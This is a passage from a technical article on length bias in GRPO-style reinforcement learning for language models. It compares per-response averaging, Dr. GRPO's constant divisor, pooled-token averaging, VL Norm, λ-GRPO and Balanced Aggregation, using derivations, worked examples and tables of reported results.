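$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L] = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[A/L] = \eta\,p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[L]\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w[1/L] - \mathbb{E}_r[1/L]\big).$$

The change in average response length includes both the shift of probability from wrong to right answers and the changes within each group. Average length rises only if the mean of $1/L$ is larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

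The table compares the four-completion example with a version in which every right answer has 250 tokens. In both, half the answers are right at the start, and right and wrong answers each average 250 tokens.

| Right answers at the start | Share right, after | Mean length of right answers, after | Mean length of wrong answers, after | Mean length of all answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 100 tokens, half 400 | 65% | 222 | 278 | 242 |
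| All 250 tokens | 62% | 250 | 278 | 261 |

The wrong answers lengthen by the same amount in both cases, yet the overall average length falls in one and rises in the other. In the four-completion example, the mean of $1/L$ is initially equal for right and wrong answers, so the average doesn't change at first, but it starts to fall once the right answers are shorter than the wrong ones. In the other version, the short wrong answers make the mean of $1/L$ larger for wrong answers from the start, so the average rises. A constant divisor would leave the average at 250 in both cases.

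Wrong answers are usually longer than right ones, which tends to make their mean $1/L$ smaller. In that case, the simplified model predicts that per-response averaging shortens the average completion. But the mean of $1/L$ depends heavily on the shortest answers, so a few short wrong answers can reverse this effect. Suppose half the answers are right with 250 tokens, a quarter are wrong with 100 and a quarter are wrong with 500. The wrong answers average 300 tokens, but their mean $1/L$ is 0.006, compared with 0.004 for the right ones. With the same amount of training as before, per-response averaging raises the overall mean length from 275 to about 284 tokens, while a constant divisor of 250 lowers it to about 270.

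The token count of Han and colleagues offers a check on these directions. For a group of $N$ completions whose tokens all have equal weight, their estimate of the pressure on length is

$$N\sigma\,(L_{\text{cor}} - L_{\text{inc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $L_{\text{cor}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ are the mean lengths of right and wrong answers. With a constant divisor $C$, the simplified model gives a drift of $\eta\,p(1-p)(\mathbb{E}_r[L]-\mathbb{E}_w[L])/C$, which has the same sign. Repeating their count with each token's advantage divided by its completion's length gives $-2\sum_i A_i/|o_i|$, which again has the same sign as the drift under per-response averaging. Both methods are rough, but one counts tokens and the other tracks whole completions, and they agree on the direction under either rule.

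### Whether low accuracy makes responses longer

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* makes a stronger claim, that per-response averaging lengthens responses when accuracy is low and shortens them when it is high. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that hard questions create a bias towards length until the model can solve most of them. The reasoning is that the averaging favours longer responses among wrong answers and shorter ones among right answers, so whether responses grow or shrink should depend on which kind of answer is more common.

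Accuracy affects how fast the overall average changes, while the direction of the change depends on the lengths. The total advantages of right and wrong answers balance at any accuracy. If a quarter of the answers are right, for example, each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, but there are three times as many wrong answers. In the formula for the overall average, accuracy $p$ appears mainly through $p(1-p)$, which is the same at 25% and 75%. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* itself accepts that the advantages balance in GRPO, which removes the reason for expecting accuracy to determine the direction.

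Among wrong answers alone, length grows faster when accuracy is higher. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the penalty on a wrong answer is $a = \sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the accuracy on the question. This is 1/3 at 10% accuracy and 3 at 90%. With the same spread of lengths, wrong answers lengthen nine times as fast per step at 90% accuracy as at 10%, though there are only a ninth as many of them.

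The claim about accuracy would hold if the advantages did not average zero. Suppose training rewards right answers with +1 and wrong ones with −1 and subtracts no baseline, and that right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths. The drift becomes

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \eta\,(1-2p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[1/L] - 1\big),$$

so responses get longer while fewer than half are right and shorter after that. This matches the turning point that Xiao and colleagues describe, but their own formula for GRPO centres the rewards.

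Training on only one kind of answer is the extreme case of imbalance. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested this on the Countdown puzzle by setting either all negative or all positive advantages to zero. With only negative advantages, answer length grew quickly early in training, as it did in a full run that divided by the standard deviation. With only positive advantages, length grew more slowly, as it did in a run without that division.

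The paper concludes that negative gradients alone caused the initial increase in response length. According to its explanation, the negative updates made the end token so unlikely that the model kept writing after it had given its answer. This mechanism doesn't involve the length divisor. The experiment also removed the balance between right and wrong answers, so it can't show that low accuracy has the same effect when both are present.

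Clipping can also change the balance between right and wrong completions in the gradient. GSPO clips whole completions instead of single tokens, and in practice its users set the clipping limits so that the probability ratio can rise further than it can fall. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, this removes more wrong completions than right ones, so right ones dominate the gradient and responses get shorter. That would explain shorter responses under GSPO, but the imbalance comes from the clipping limits and would not make responses longer when accuracy is low.

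Hard questions could also produce longer responses because they need more reasoning. If right answers to a hard question are long and many wrong ones are quick guesses, $1/L$ is larger among the wrong answers and per-response averaging raises the average length. A constant divisor would also raise it, because training would still shift probability towards the longer, right answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* calls this kind of change reward-driven and gives an example from a vision-language model trained with GSPO. Response length collapsed when the model was trained on a set of mostly visual science questions, but grew under the same loss when a set of harder mathematics problems was added. The paper attributes this growth to the more complex reasoning these problems require.

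Prompt selection can also link low accuracy with long responses. *NGRPO* (2025) compares several training methods and finds that responses during training are longer for two methods that drop groups in which every answer is right. It attributes both the extra length and the lower average reward to this filtering, which leaves harder problems. For one of the two methods, *DAPO*, responses to evaluation questions steadily shortened during the same training.

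Questions that the model never solves have no direct effect in GRPO, because a group of wrong answers contributes no gradient whatever the divisor. Responses to these questions can still get longer if the network generalises from questions with mixed results. Even when the model solves a question 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer. Xiao and colleagues counted a question as hard if the model solved it at most twice in eight attempts, which includes questions it never solved. For their final training set, they removed the questions that the model always or never solved, because these provide hardly any signal.

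### Wrong answers at the token limit

Han and colleagues observe that GRPO almost always gives overlong answers a negative advantage, which discourages lengthening. Per-response averaging weakens this effect most for answers that reach the length limit, because they are the longest.

The limit also makes the predicted curve S-shaped. Suppose wrong answers either stop at 1,000 tokens or are truncated at a limit of 4,000, and let $q$ be the truncated share. The bracket in the drift formula then equals $2.25\,q(1-q)$, which is about 0.20 when 10% are truncated, 0.56 when half are, and 0.20 again at 90%. For a fixed penalty on wrong answers, their mean length should therefore grow slowly at first, then faster, and then level off as nearly all reach the limit.

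Once all the wrong answers reach the token limit, they are equally long, and the bias can no longer favour longer ones over shorter ones. A flat length curve near the limit is therefore compatible with a strong bias. If the limit is raised, lengths can vary again and growth can resume. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses jumped in length when DeepSeek doubled the token limit, which fits this pattern, but the jump fits equally well if useful reasoning needed more tokens than the old limit allowed.

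### When the reward stops improving

In the simplified model, accuracy keeps rising until every answer is right, because training can always shift probability from a wrong answer to a right one. A real network may plateau well before that, at a point where the true policy gradient is zero and no small change to its parameters would improve the expected reward. With a constant divisor, answer length should then stop changing systematically, though individual updates still add noise.

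Under per-response averaging, the gradient is generally not zero at such a plateau, because dividing by length changes the relative weight of each completion. Training can continue to change the network in ways that hardly affect accuracy. For example, it can favour continuing a hopeless attempt to token 400 over ending it at token 100. Both options earn a reward of zero, so the reward does not counteract the preference for the longer one.

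To see what happens to the average, suppose the network can shift probability among wrong answers and among right answers, but can no longer turn wrong answers into right ones. With accuracy fixed at $p$, the drift becomes

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \eta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_w[L]\,\mathbb{E}_w[1/L] - \mathbb{E}_r[L]\,\mathbb{E}_r[1/L]\big).$$

With accuracy fixed, the average length rises if wrong answers vary more in length, relative to their mean, than right ones do. Such a difference seems plausible when some wrong answers stop early and others loop. It no longer matters that wrong answers are initially longer, because training isn't replacing them with shorter right ones. In the example where every right answer has 250 tokens, fixing accuracy at 50% raises the final average from 261 to 264 tokens. If right and wrong answers start with the same relative spread, the overall average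 has no initial drift, even though the average lengths of the two groups are moving apart.

Liu and colleagues report that with GRPO, response length kept increasing after reward growth had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO restrained this growth in length. Earlier in training, length and reward rose together under both methods, so the first part of the curve does little to distinguish them. Liu and colleagues also warn that GRPO can make length and accuracy rise together in a Llama model, which could give the mistaken impression that long reasoning has emerged.

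Growth in response length while reward is flat does not prove a bias. The average reward can stay flat while the model improves on some questions and gets worse on others. The added text may also help in ways that the reward for a single answer doesn't capture. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared separately trained models with different average response lengths and asked each one the same questions many times. In several settings, as responses got longer, the accuracy of individual answers levelled off or fell and the answers became more scattered, but the most common answer to each question was right more often.

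## Replacing the length with a constant

Per-response averaging produces a length bias because its divisor depends on the completion that the model happened to sample. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", divides every completion's sum by the same number $C$ instead. Liu and colleagues also drop the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the objective becomes

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{C}\sum_t \min\big(r_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde{A}_i\big)\right], \qquad \tilde{A}_i = R_i - \bar{R}.$$

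The first change takes one line of code. Liu and colleagues use the token limit as $C$ but note that other constants also work and change only the size of the gradient. With a limit of 3,000 tokens and completions of about 600, the gradient is roughly a fifth as large as under per-response averaging. Fontana and colleagues showed that AdamW largely cancels such a uniform change, so the exact value of $C$ rarely matters. If the trainers raise the token limit during the run, $C$ may change with it, but it is still the same for every completion in a batch.

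### Dropping the standard deviation

The second change, removing the division by the standard deviation, alters how much each question counts and is unrelated to length. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers a total weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the wrong ones $-\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without the division, the weights are $p(1-p)$ and $-p(1-p)$, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) sets out. A question that the model solves half the time then counts 5.3 times as much as one it solves 5% of the time, compared with 2.3 times under GRPO.

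For a single question, dividing by the standard deviation does not change the direction of the expected update. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for GRPO with this division but without the length divisor, the expected update is the true gradient multiplied by a factor that depends only on the success rate. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), Davis and Recht proved that GRPO maximises an arcsine transform of the expected reward. As a check, differentiating $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate, gives $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

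*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* goes further and treats the three methods as different ways of handling the standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero. This fairly describes how the methods weight questions, but it omits the averaging rule, which also differs among the three.

### The proof

Liu and colleagues prove that, before clipping, the new loss gives the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by $1/C$. Both gradients contain the same plain sum of token terms, each multiplied by the same advantage. The remaining step is to show that the group's mean reward is a valid baseline.

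In symbols, the earlier argument that a baseline $B$ averages out if it doesn't depend on the chosen token is

$$\sum_{o_t} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)\, B\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t) = B\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{o_t} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid s_t) = B\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The group mean doesn't quite meet this condition, because it includes the completion's own reward, which depends on every token in the completion. But the own reward can be separated out:

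$$R_i - \bar{R} = \frac{G-1}{G}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\right).$$

The bracket contains the completion's reward minus the mean reward of the others. The model sampled the others independently, so their mean meets the condition. The bracket is also the advantage used in REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. (REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and RLOO is a version of it that uses the other samples as the baseline.) Dr. GRPO's expected gradient for a question is therefore

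$$\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{C}\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

In the earlier group of 16 completions with 4 right answers, a right answer has an advantage of 1 − 4/16 = 0.75 under Dr. GRPO and 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 under RLOO. A wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 under Dr. GRPO and about −0.267 under RLOO. In both cases the Dr. GRPO advantage is 15/16 of the RLOO advantage, so Dr. GRPO behaves like RLOO with a learning rate about 6% lower.

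The same steps show what goes wrong when each sum is divided by its own length. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, works out the expected update for rewards centred on a batch mean. For several completions of one question, with lengths $L$ and a success rate $p$, it is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R/L] - p\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/L]\Big).$$

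The second term is the push towards longer completions described earlier, which arises because the baseline no longer averages out. Schwab also shows that this update generally isn't the gradient of any function of the parameters, whereas dividing by the standard deviation gives an update that climbs a different objective. If the training program instead subtracted the average reward weighted by $1/L$ as its baseline, the update would follow the gradient of that weighted average, in which short completions count for more.

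The proof for Dr. GRPO assumes that a completion's reward doesn't depend on the others in its group. This is true when a checker marks each completion right or wrong, but not when, for example, a completion earns a bonus for being shorter than the others, because each completion then affects the rewards that make up its own baseline. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) removes this dependence by recomputing the other completions' rewards as if that completion had never been sampled.

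### What "unbiased" covers

A gradient estimate is unbiased if its average over all the groups the current policy might produce equals the true gradient, up to a fixed positive factor. The true gradient is the gradient of the expected reward under the rules of the run, including the token limit.

An unbiased gradient estimate doesn't guarantee short answers. If longer attempts at a question are more often right, the true gradient makes answers longer, and Dr. GRPO follows it. Unbiasedness also doesn't guarantee that a single estimate is close to the average, or that training will be stable.

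The guarantee is exact only for the first update on each batch. After that, clipping removes some tokens from the gradient, and the probability ratios correct for the change in each token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. Dr. GRPO keeps both the clipping and the ratios from PPO. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues classify PPO and GRPO as "heuristic" policy gradients, which clipping or normalisation can bias, and RLOO as unbiased. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which contain no information about correct answers, and found that RLOO did not change the model's performance. An unbiased method should have no effect here, since the expected gradient of a random reward is zero. They attribute unexpected changes in performance under the other methods to the heuristics.

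Even an exactly unbiased gradient doesn't produce a step in the direction of the true gradient, because AdamW rescales each parameter's step separately.

### Long completions and noise

Without a length divisor, longer completions add more noise to the gradient. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, approximate the variance of a completion's gradient as $V L$, where $V$ is the variance contributed by one token and $L$ is the completion's length. The approximation treats the tokens' gradients as uncorrelated and equally noisy. To check it, they sampled 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to one mathematics question and found that the squared distance between each response's gradient and the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to the response's length.

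Suppose 15 completions in a group have 500 tokens each and one loops until it reaches 8,000. With a constant divisor, the looping completion contributes 8,000 of the 15,500 token terms and, on this approximation, 52% of the variance. With per-response averaging, it contributes 0.4% of the variance. Halving every weight halves both the noise and the signal, so He, Luo and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the norm of the expected gradient. In this group, the resulting relative noise is 35% higher with the constant divisor than with per-response averaging, so the constant divisor would need about 1.8 times as many samples to match it. The calculation assumes that completions of every length carry the same signal on average, which is doubtful for one that loops.

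More samples reduce noise but not bias, so the constant divisor gives the more accurate gradient when the batch is large enough. With a small batch, per-response averaging may come closer to the true gradient despite its bias. The batch size at which the constant divisor becomes more accurate depends on how widely the lengths vary, and a wide spread increases both the noise and the bias.

Changing the baseline can reduce the noise without changing the average update. With a constant divisor, any baseline independent of the completion is allowed, so one can choose the one that gives the least variance. Zhou and colleagues prove that in large groups the mean reward works as well as the true success rate would. But if the squared size of a completion's gradient is proportional to its length, the best baseline is the mean reward weighted by length. Suppose half the answers are right with 250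 tokens and half are wrong with 750. The ordinary mean reward is 0.5 and the length-weighted mean is 0.25. Using the length-weighted mean changes the advantage of the long wrong answers from −0.5 to −0.25 and that of the short right ones from 0.5 to 0.75, and the mean squared size of the gradient falls by 25%. The long wrong answers get a smaller penalty, but all answers with the same reward still get the same advantage, so the expected gradient doesn't change. Schwab notes that Cognition, which builds coding agents, uses a length-weighted baseline in its SWE-2 system to reduce variance.

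### Equal influence for every completion

In July 2026, Ding, Zhang and colleagues argued in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* that no weight based on length can both keep the gradient unbiased and give every completion equal influence.

Let $w(L)$ be the weight on every token of a completion of length $L$. Two wrong answers to the same question have the same advantage, so the true gradient multiplies the gradients of their log-probabilities by the same number. To preserve this for answers of 100 and 400 tokens, $w(100)$ must equal $w(400)$. The same holds for every pair of lengths, so $w$ must be constant. But the total weight of a completion is $L \times w(L)$, which is the same for all completions only if $w$ is proportional to $1/L$. Both conditions can hold only if all completions have the same length.

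Token weights of $L^{\alpha-1}$ interpolate between GRPO's length divisor ($\alpha = 0$) and Dr. GRPO's constant ($\alpha = 1$). Setting $\alpha = 1/2$ reduces the length bias without removing it. A token in a 400-token completion then has half the weight of one in a 100-token completion, and the longer completion as a whole has twice the weight of the shorter one.

Schwab points out that the impossibility result rests on explicit assumptions about which policies the model can represent. Some assumption is necessary because, if every right answer has 100 tokens and every wrong one 400, dividing by length does not change the direction of the expected gradient. The bias arises only when answers with the same reward vary in length, and the drift formulas for wrong and right answers depend on the same variation.

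The theorem poses a dilemma only for someone who wants completions to have equal influence. Maximising expected reward doesn't require this, for the reasons given earlier against equal weight per completion. Influence can also be measured in more than one way. Ding and colleagues' criterion matches total token weight, but how far a completion moves the parameters is an equally reasonable measure. If the tokens' gradients are roughly uncorrelated, as He, Luo and colleagues assume, the size of their sum grows with $\sqrt{L}$ rather than $L$. Dividing by $L$ then overcorrects, and a 400-token completion moves the parameters half as far as a 100-token one. Equal movement would require dividing by $\sqrt{L}$. A better argument for giving long completions less weight is that they are noisy, but that concerns the number of samples, not what training should aim for.

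### When a biased update still raises the reward

A biased update may still improve the model. Schwab proves that if training could adjust the probability of every completion separately, a natural-gradient step on the length-divided loss would never lower the expected reward when answers are scored right or wrong. This agrees with the simplified model above, where accuracy keeps rising under either divisor.

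Ordinary gradient steps lack this guarantee. In Schwab's counterexample, a model gives a wrong answer of 100 steps with probability 10%, a right answer of one step with probability 10%, and a right answer of 100 steps with probability 80%. The length-divided update strongly raises the score of the one-step answer and lowers the scores of the other two. Because an ordinary gradient step also scales each change by the answer's current probability, the score of the long right answer falls much more than that of the wrong answer. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the wrong answer is more likely than before.

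This requires an extreme spread of lengths. With these probabilities, the long right answer has to be more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also checked 1,176 combinations of probabilities for the three answers. The update lowered the success rate in 13% of them at a length ratio of 100, and in none at ratios of 10 or less. These combinations were invented, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in practice.

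Less expectedly, length division ended with the higher reward in a small simulated task, where the policy could finish at once or go through longer branches of 50 to 150 steps. After 512 samples, the average reward had fallen by 0.004 with length division and risen by 0.021 without it. After 8,192 samples the order had reversed, with 0.971 for length division and 0.955 for the unnormalised update. The same reversal occurred at all three learning rates that Schwab tried. Part of the reason is that finishing at once always earned the full reward, so a preference for short successes eventually led to the best behaviour. On a task where the best answers are long, the same preference would steer the policy away from them.

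### Weights chosen to reduce variance

*VL Norm*, which He, Luo and colleagues first called *ΔL Normalization*, claims to avoid the trade-off between bias and variance. It multiplies each completion's summed gradient by

$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}},$$

where $M$ is a constant, set to the token limit in their experiments. This $\alpha$ runs the opposite way from the one in the impossibility result: 0 gives the constant divisor, and 1 gives the lowest variance under their approximation. The weights in a group always add up to $1/M$. If every completion's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, they argue, then so is any weighted sum with a fixed total.

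That would be correct if the lengths were fixed in advance, but the model samples each completion's length, and the weights depend on it. Among completions of exactly 400 tokens, the average gradient of the log-probability is nonzero and points in the direction that makes 400-token completions more common. The baseline therefore doesn't cancel within each length, and weighting the lengths differently leaves a remainder. At $\alpha = 1$, the relative weights within a group are exactly those of GRPO, so the preference for long wrong answers over short ones remains.

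*VL Norm* changes the scale of whole groups by giving each the same total weight. GRPO gives less total weight to a question whose completions are all long, and its gradients shrink as responses grow during training. The unequal weighting matters more, because AdamW can compensate for a gradual shrinking of all gradients but not for the relative weights of questions in one batch.

He, Luo and colleagues compared the rules on the Countdown number puzzle and on mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a token limit of 3,072. All runs below divide advantages by the standard deviation, so only the averaging differs. Scores are accuracies averaged over eight attempts per question.

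| Weighting | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response | 0.811 | 0.827 | 0.509 | 0.573 | 0.680 |
| Constant divisor | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.502 | 0.576 | 0.662 |
| *VL Norm*, α = 1 | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.506 | 0.590 | 0.691 |

The constant divisor did worst on Countdown, where responses often ran past the token limit. Its Countdown runs also showed sudden jumps in the randomness of the model's output, often followed by drops in accuracy. Both results are consistent with long completions dominating the update. On mathematics, per-response averaging and the constant divisor were within 0.01 of each other. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen on the same test questions, so they provide little evidence of how a run would end without that choice. *VL Norm* at $\alpha = 1$ gives responses within each group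 the same relative weights as GRPO, so its lead over GRPO can't come from removing the length bias.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, learn the weights during training. They standardise each completion's length within its group, so that the average length maps to 1 and nearly all others fall between 2/3 and 4/3. They raise this value to a power $\lambda$ and apply a softmax, which gives positive weights with a fixed total. A positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to tokens in long completions, a negative one gives more to tokens in short completions, and zero weights them equally. They start $\lambda$ at zero and adjust it by gradient descent on the same loss as the model. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 1.9, 1.0 and 1.7 points for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. About half of the smallest model's gain came from one benchmark,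 AMC.

The loss may not be a good guide to $\lambda$. At a probability ratio of 1, the value of the objective is a weighted sum of advantages, so training can raise it immediately by moving weight from tokens with negative advantages to tokens with positive ones, whether or not the model gets better at mathematics. If wrong answers are longer than right ones, as they usually are, this pushes $\lambda$ below zero and brings back the bias that Dr. GRPO was meant to remove.

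Wang, Zhao and colleagues didn't run Dr. GRPO for comparison. They reasoned that within a group, Dr. GRPO differs from pooled-token averaging only by a common factor, the group's mean length. This is true for a single question, but the factor varies between questions, so the two rules can still weight the questions in a batch differently.

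## Averaging over all tokens in a group or batch

Pooled-token averaging gives every token in a group the same weight, as a constant divisor does, but its divisor still depends on the lengths of the sampled responses. *DAPO* argued for this rule in March 2025, and later recipes have adopted it for similar reasons.

### DAPO's case for pooling the tokens

*DAPO* objects to per-response averaging because it gives each token in a long completion a small weight. This makes it harder for the model to learn the reasoning in good long completions, and it barely penalises the gibberish or repetition that bad ones often degenerate into. With pooled tokens, the update reinforces or suppresses a pattern equally strongly in short and long completions.

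*DAPO* supports this with plots of response length and entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. According to the paper, per-response averaging caused an "unhealthy" increase in both length and entropy. It associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetitive text, so both increases fit its account of long bad completions.

Pooled-token averaging had a small effect on accuracy. *DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B, adding its changes one at a time and measuring accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem. Plain GRPO reached 30%, and three other changes raised this to 41%. Pooled-token averaging then raised it to 42%, and discarding groups with identical rewards raised it to 50%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one percentage point is about a third of a problem. *DAPO* acknowledges that the gain is small but defends the rule as making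 training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

The order of the changes may have hidden part of the averaging rule's effect. Two earlier changes also dealt with overlong completions. One ignored the loss on completions that hit the token limit, and the other subtracted a penalty that rose from 0 to 1 as a completion grew from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens. These changes had already partly controlled long failures, so the averaging rule had less to fix. But a one-point difference in a single sequence of runs is weak evidence that the rule improves accuracy at all.

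### A divisor that still depends on the samples

The weight that all the tokens share still depends on each completion's own length. If a completion has $L$ tokens and the others in the pool have $S$ tokens between them, its implied reward is

$$\frac{A}{L+S}.$$

Suppose the other 15 completions in a group of 16 average 250 tokens, so that $S = 3{,}750$. If the last completion has 100 tokens, each token in the group has a weight of 1/3,850. If it has 400 tokens, the weight is 1/4,150, which is 7% lower. Under per-response averaging, the weight on that completion's tokens would be 75% lower. So some length bias remains after pooling, in the same direction but much weaker.

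The bias shrinks as the pool grows. With only two completions in a group, the same change from 100 to 400 tokens would lower the weight by 46%. With 128 groups of 16 completions pooled together, it would lower the weight by about 0.06%. These figures are a new calculation, not a published result, but they suggest the remaining bias is negligible in a large batch.

The size of the pool also determines how much each question counts. *DAPO*'s formula divides by the token total of one group, whereas other accounts of the same rule divide by the total of the whole batch. If two questions have 16 completions each, averaging 200 tokens for one and 2,000 for the other, dividing by group totals gives a token from the first question ten times the weight of a token from the second. Dividing by the batch total gives all tokens equal weight. For a given batch, using the batch total instead of a constant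 divisor changes only the size of the step, which AdamW largely evens out.

### When wrong answers are longer than right ones

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem with pooling, which it calls sign-length coupling. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ completions in a group are correct. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct completion an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each incorrect one an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Let $\bar{T}_+$ and $\bar{T}_-$ be the mean lengths of the correct and incorrect completions.

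The right completions contain $k\bar{T}_+$ tokens in total. Multiplying this by their advantage gives $\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar{T}_+$, and the same step for the wrong completions gives $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\bar{T}_-$. If $N$ is the total number of tokens in the group, the pooled objective is therefore

$$J_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar{T}_+\,\bar{\delta}_+ - \bar{T}_-\,\bar{\delta}_-\right).$$

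$\bar{\delta}_+$ and $\bar{\delta}_-$ are the average token terms in right and wrong completions, excluding the advantage. Under per-response averaging, the lengths disappear from the bracket and the two parts have equal weight. Under pooling, the class with longer completions has more weight. If right completions average 250 tokens and wrong ones 750, the negative part of the update has three times the total weight of the positive part. With the average lengths that Fatemi and colleagues measured for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500, the ratio would be 3.3.

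This imbalance affects the value of the loss. At a probability ratio of 1, each token contributes its answer's advantage to the objective. If half the answers are right, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the objective in the 250 and 750 example is (250 − 750)/1,000 = −0.5. The loss is therefore +0.5, whereas per-response averaging would give exactly zero. Huang and colleagues observed this difference when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. The loss stayed far above zero with pooling and fluctuated around zero with per-response averaging.

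They take these curves to confirm their theory. The curves do confirm the arithmetic, but pooling gives a positive loss whenever wrong answers are longer, whether or not training is going well.

The imbalance is also probably not a bias in the strict sense. The true policy gradient puts the full advantage on every token, so it has the same imbalance, as does Dr. GRPO with its constant divisor. Let $m$ be the mean advantage per token, which is −0.5 in the example. Subtracting $m$ from every advantage would balance the two parts and change the gradient by $m$ times the sum of all the completions' log-probability gradients. That sum has an expected value of zero, so for a fixed $m$ the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, which suggests that the imbalance mainly adds noise.

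Noise can still damage a run, particularly when the trainer takes several steps on one batch. PPO's clipping does not limit the update for a token that has a negative advantage and a rising probability, and the gradient for such a token grows with the probability ratio. If long wrong answers fill most of the batch, more tokens can receive these large gradients.

### Balanced Aggregation

The remedy from Huang and colleagues is to average the two classes separately. Balanced Aggregation takes the mean over all tokens in right completions and the mean over all tokens in wrong ones, then combines them in proportion to the number of completions in each class:

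$$J_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{right}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t} + \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

$N_+$ and $N_-$ are the token totals of the two classes. The table shows the weight of one token under each rule in an invented group of four completions.

| Completion | Per-response | Pooled-token | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 1/400 | 1/1600 | 1/800 |
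| Right, 300 tokens | 1/1200 | 1/1600 | 1/800 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 1/800 | 1/1600 | 1/2400 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 1/4000 | 1/1600 | 1/2400 |
| Total weight, right / wrong | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Balanced Aggregation gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, as per-response averaging does. Within each class it weights all tokens equally, so a long wrong answer no longer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

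The exception is a class with few members. If a group contains only one wrong answer, $N_-$ is that answer's length, and its tokens have the same weight as under per-response averaging. The length bias therefore returns for questions the model nearly always solves.

Huang and colleagues tested the three rules inside the *DAPO* recipe, with everything else held fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps, with token limits of 2,048 and 8,192. They trained each model separately on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). The scores below are percentage accuracies averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with eight attempts per question. The first number is the best score during training and the second is the score at the last step.

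| Training set and model | Per-response | Pooled-token | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.78 / 34.46 | 35.95 / 33.64 | 36.34 / 34.24 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.47 / 44.81 | 48.76 / 43.60 | 49.28 / 46.95 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.05 / 31.72 | 35.39 / 32.92 | 34.23 / 33.19 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.12 / 46.14 | 48.42 / 43.49 | 48.79 / 46.40 |

Balanced Aggregation had the best final score in three of the four settings but the best peak in only two. Its main advantage is that it loses less accuracy late in training. From peak to last step, accuracy fell by an average of 2.0 points with Balanced Aggregation, 2.6 with per-response averaging and 3.7 with pooling.

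Huang and colleagues also report that, of the two standard rules, pooling does better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and per-response averaging does better on Qwen3-1.7B. Six of the eight comparisons in the table fit this pattern. The exceptions are the final scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k and the peak scores for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris. When measured by the share of questions solved at least once in eight attempts, pooling had the higher peak in all four settings. Many of these gaps are under one point, and Huang and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs, so this difference between the models is tentative.

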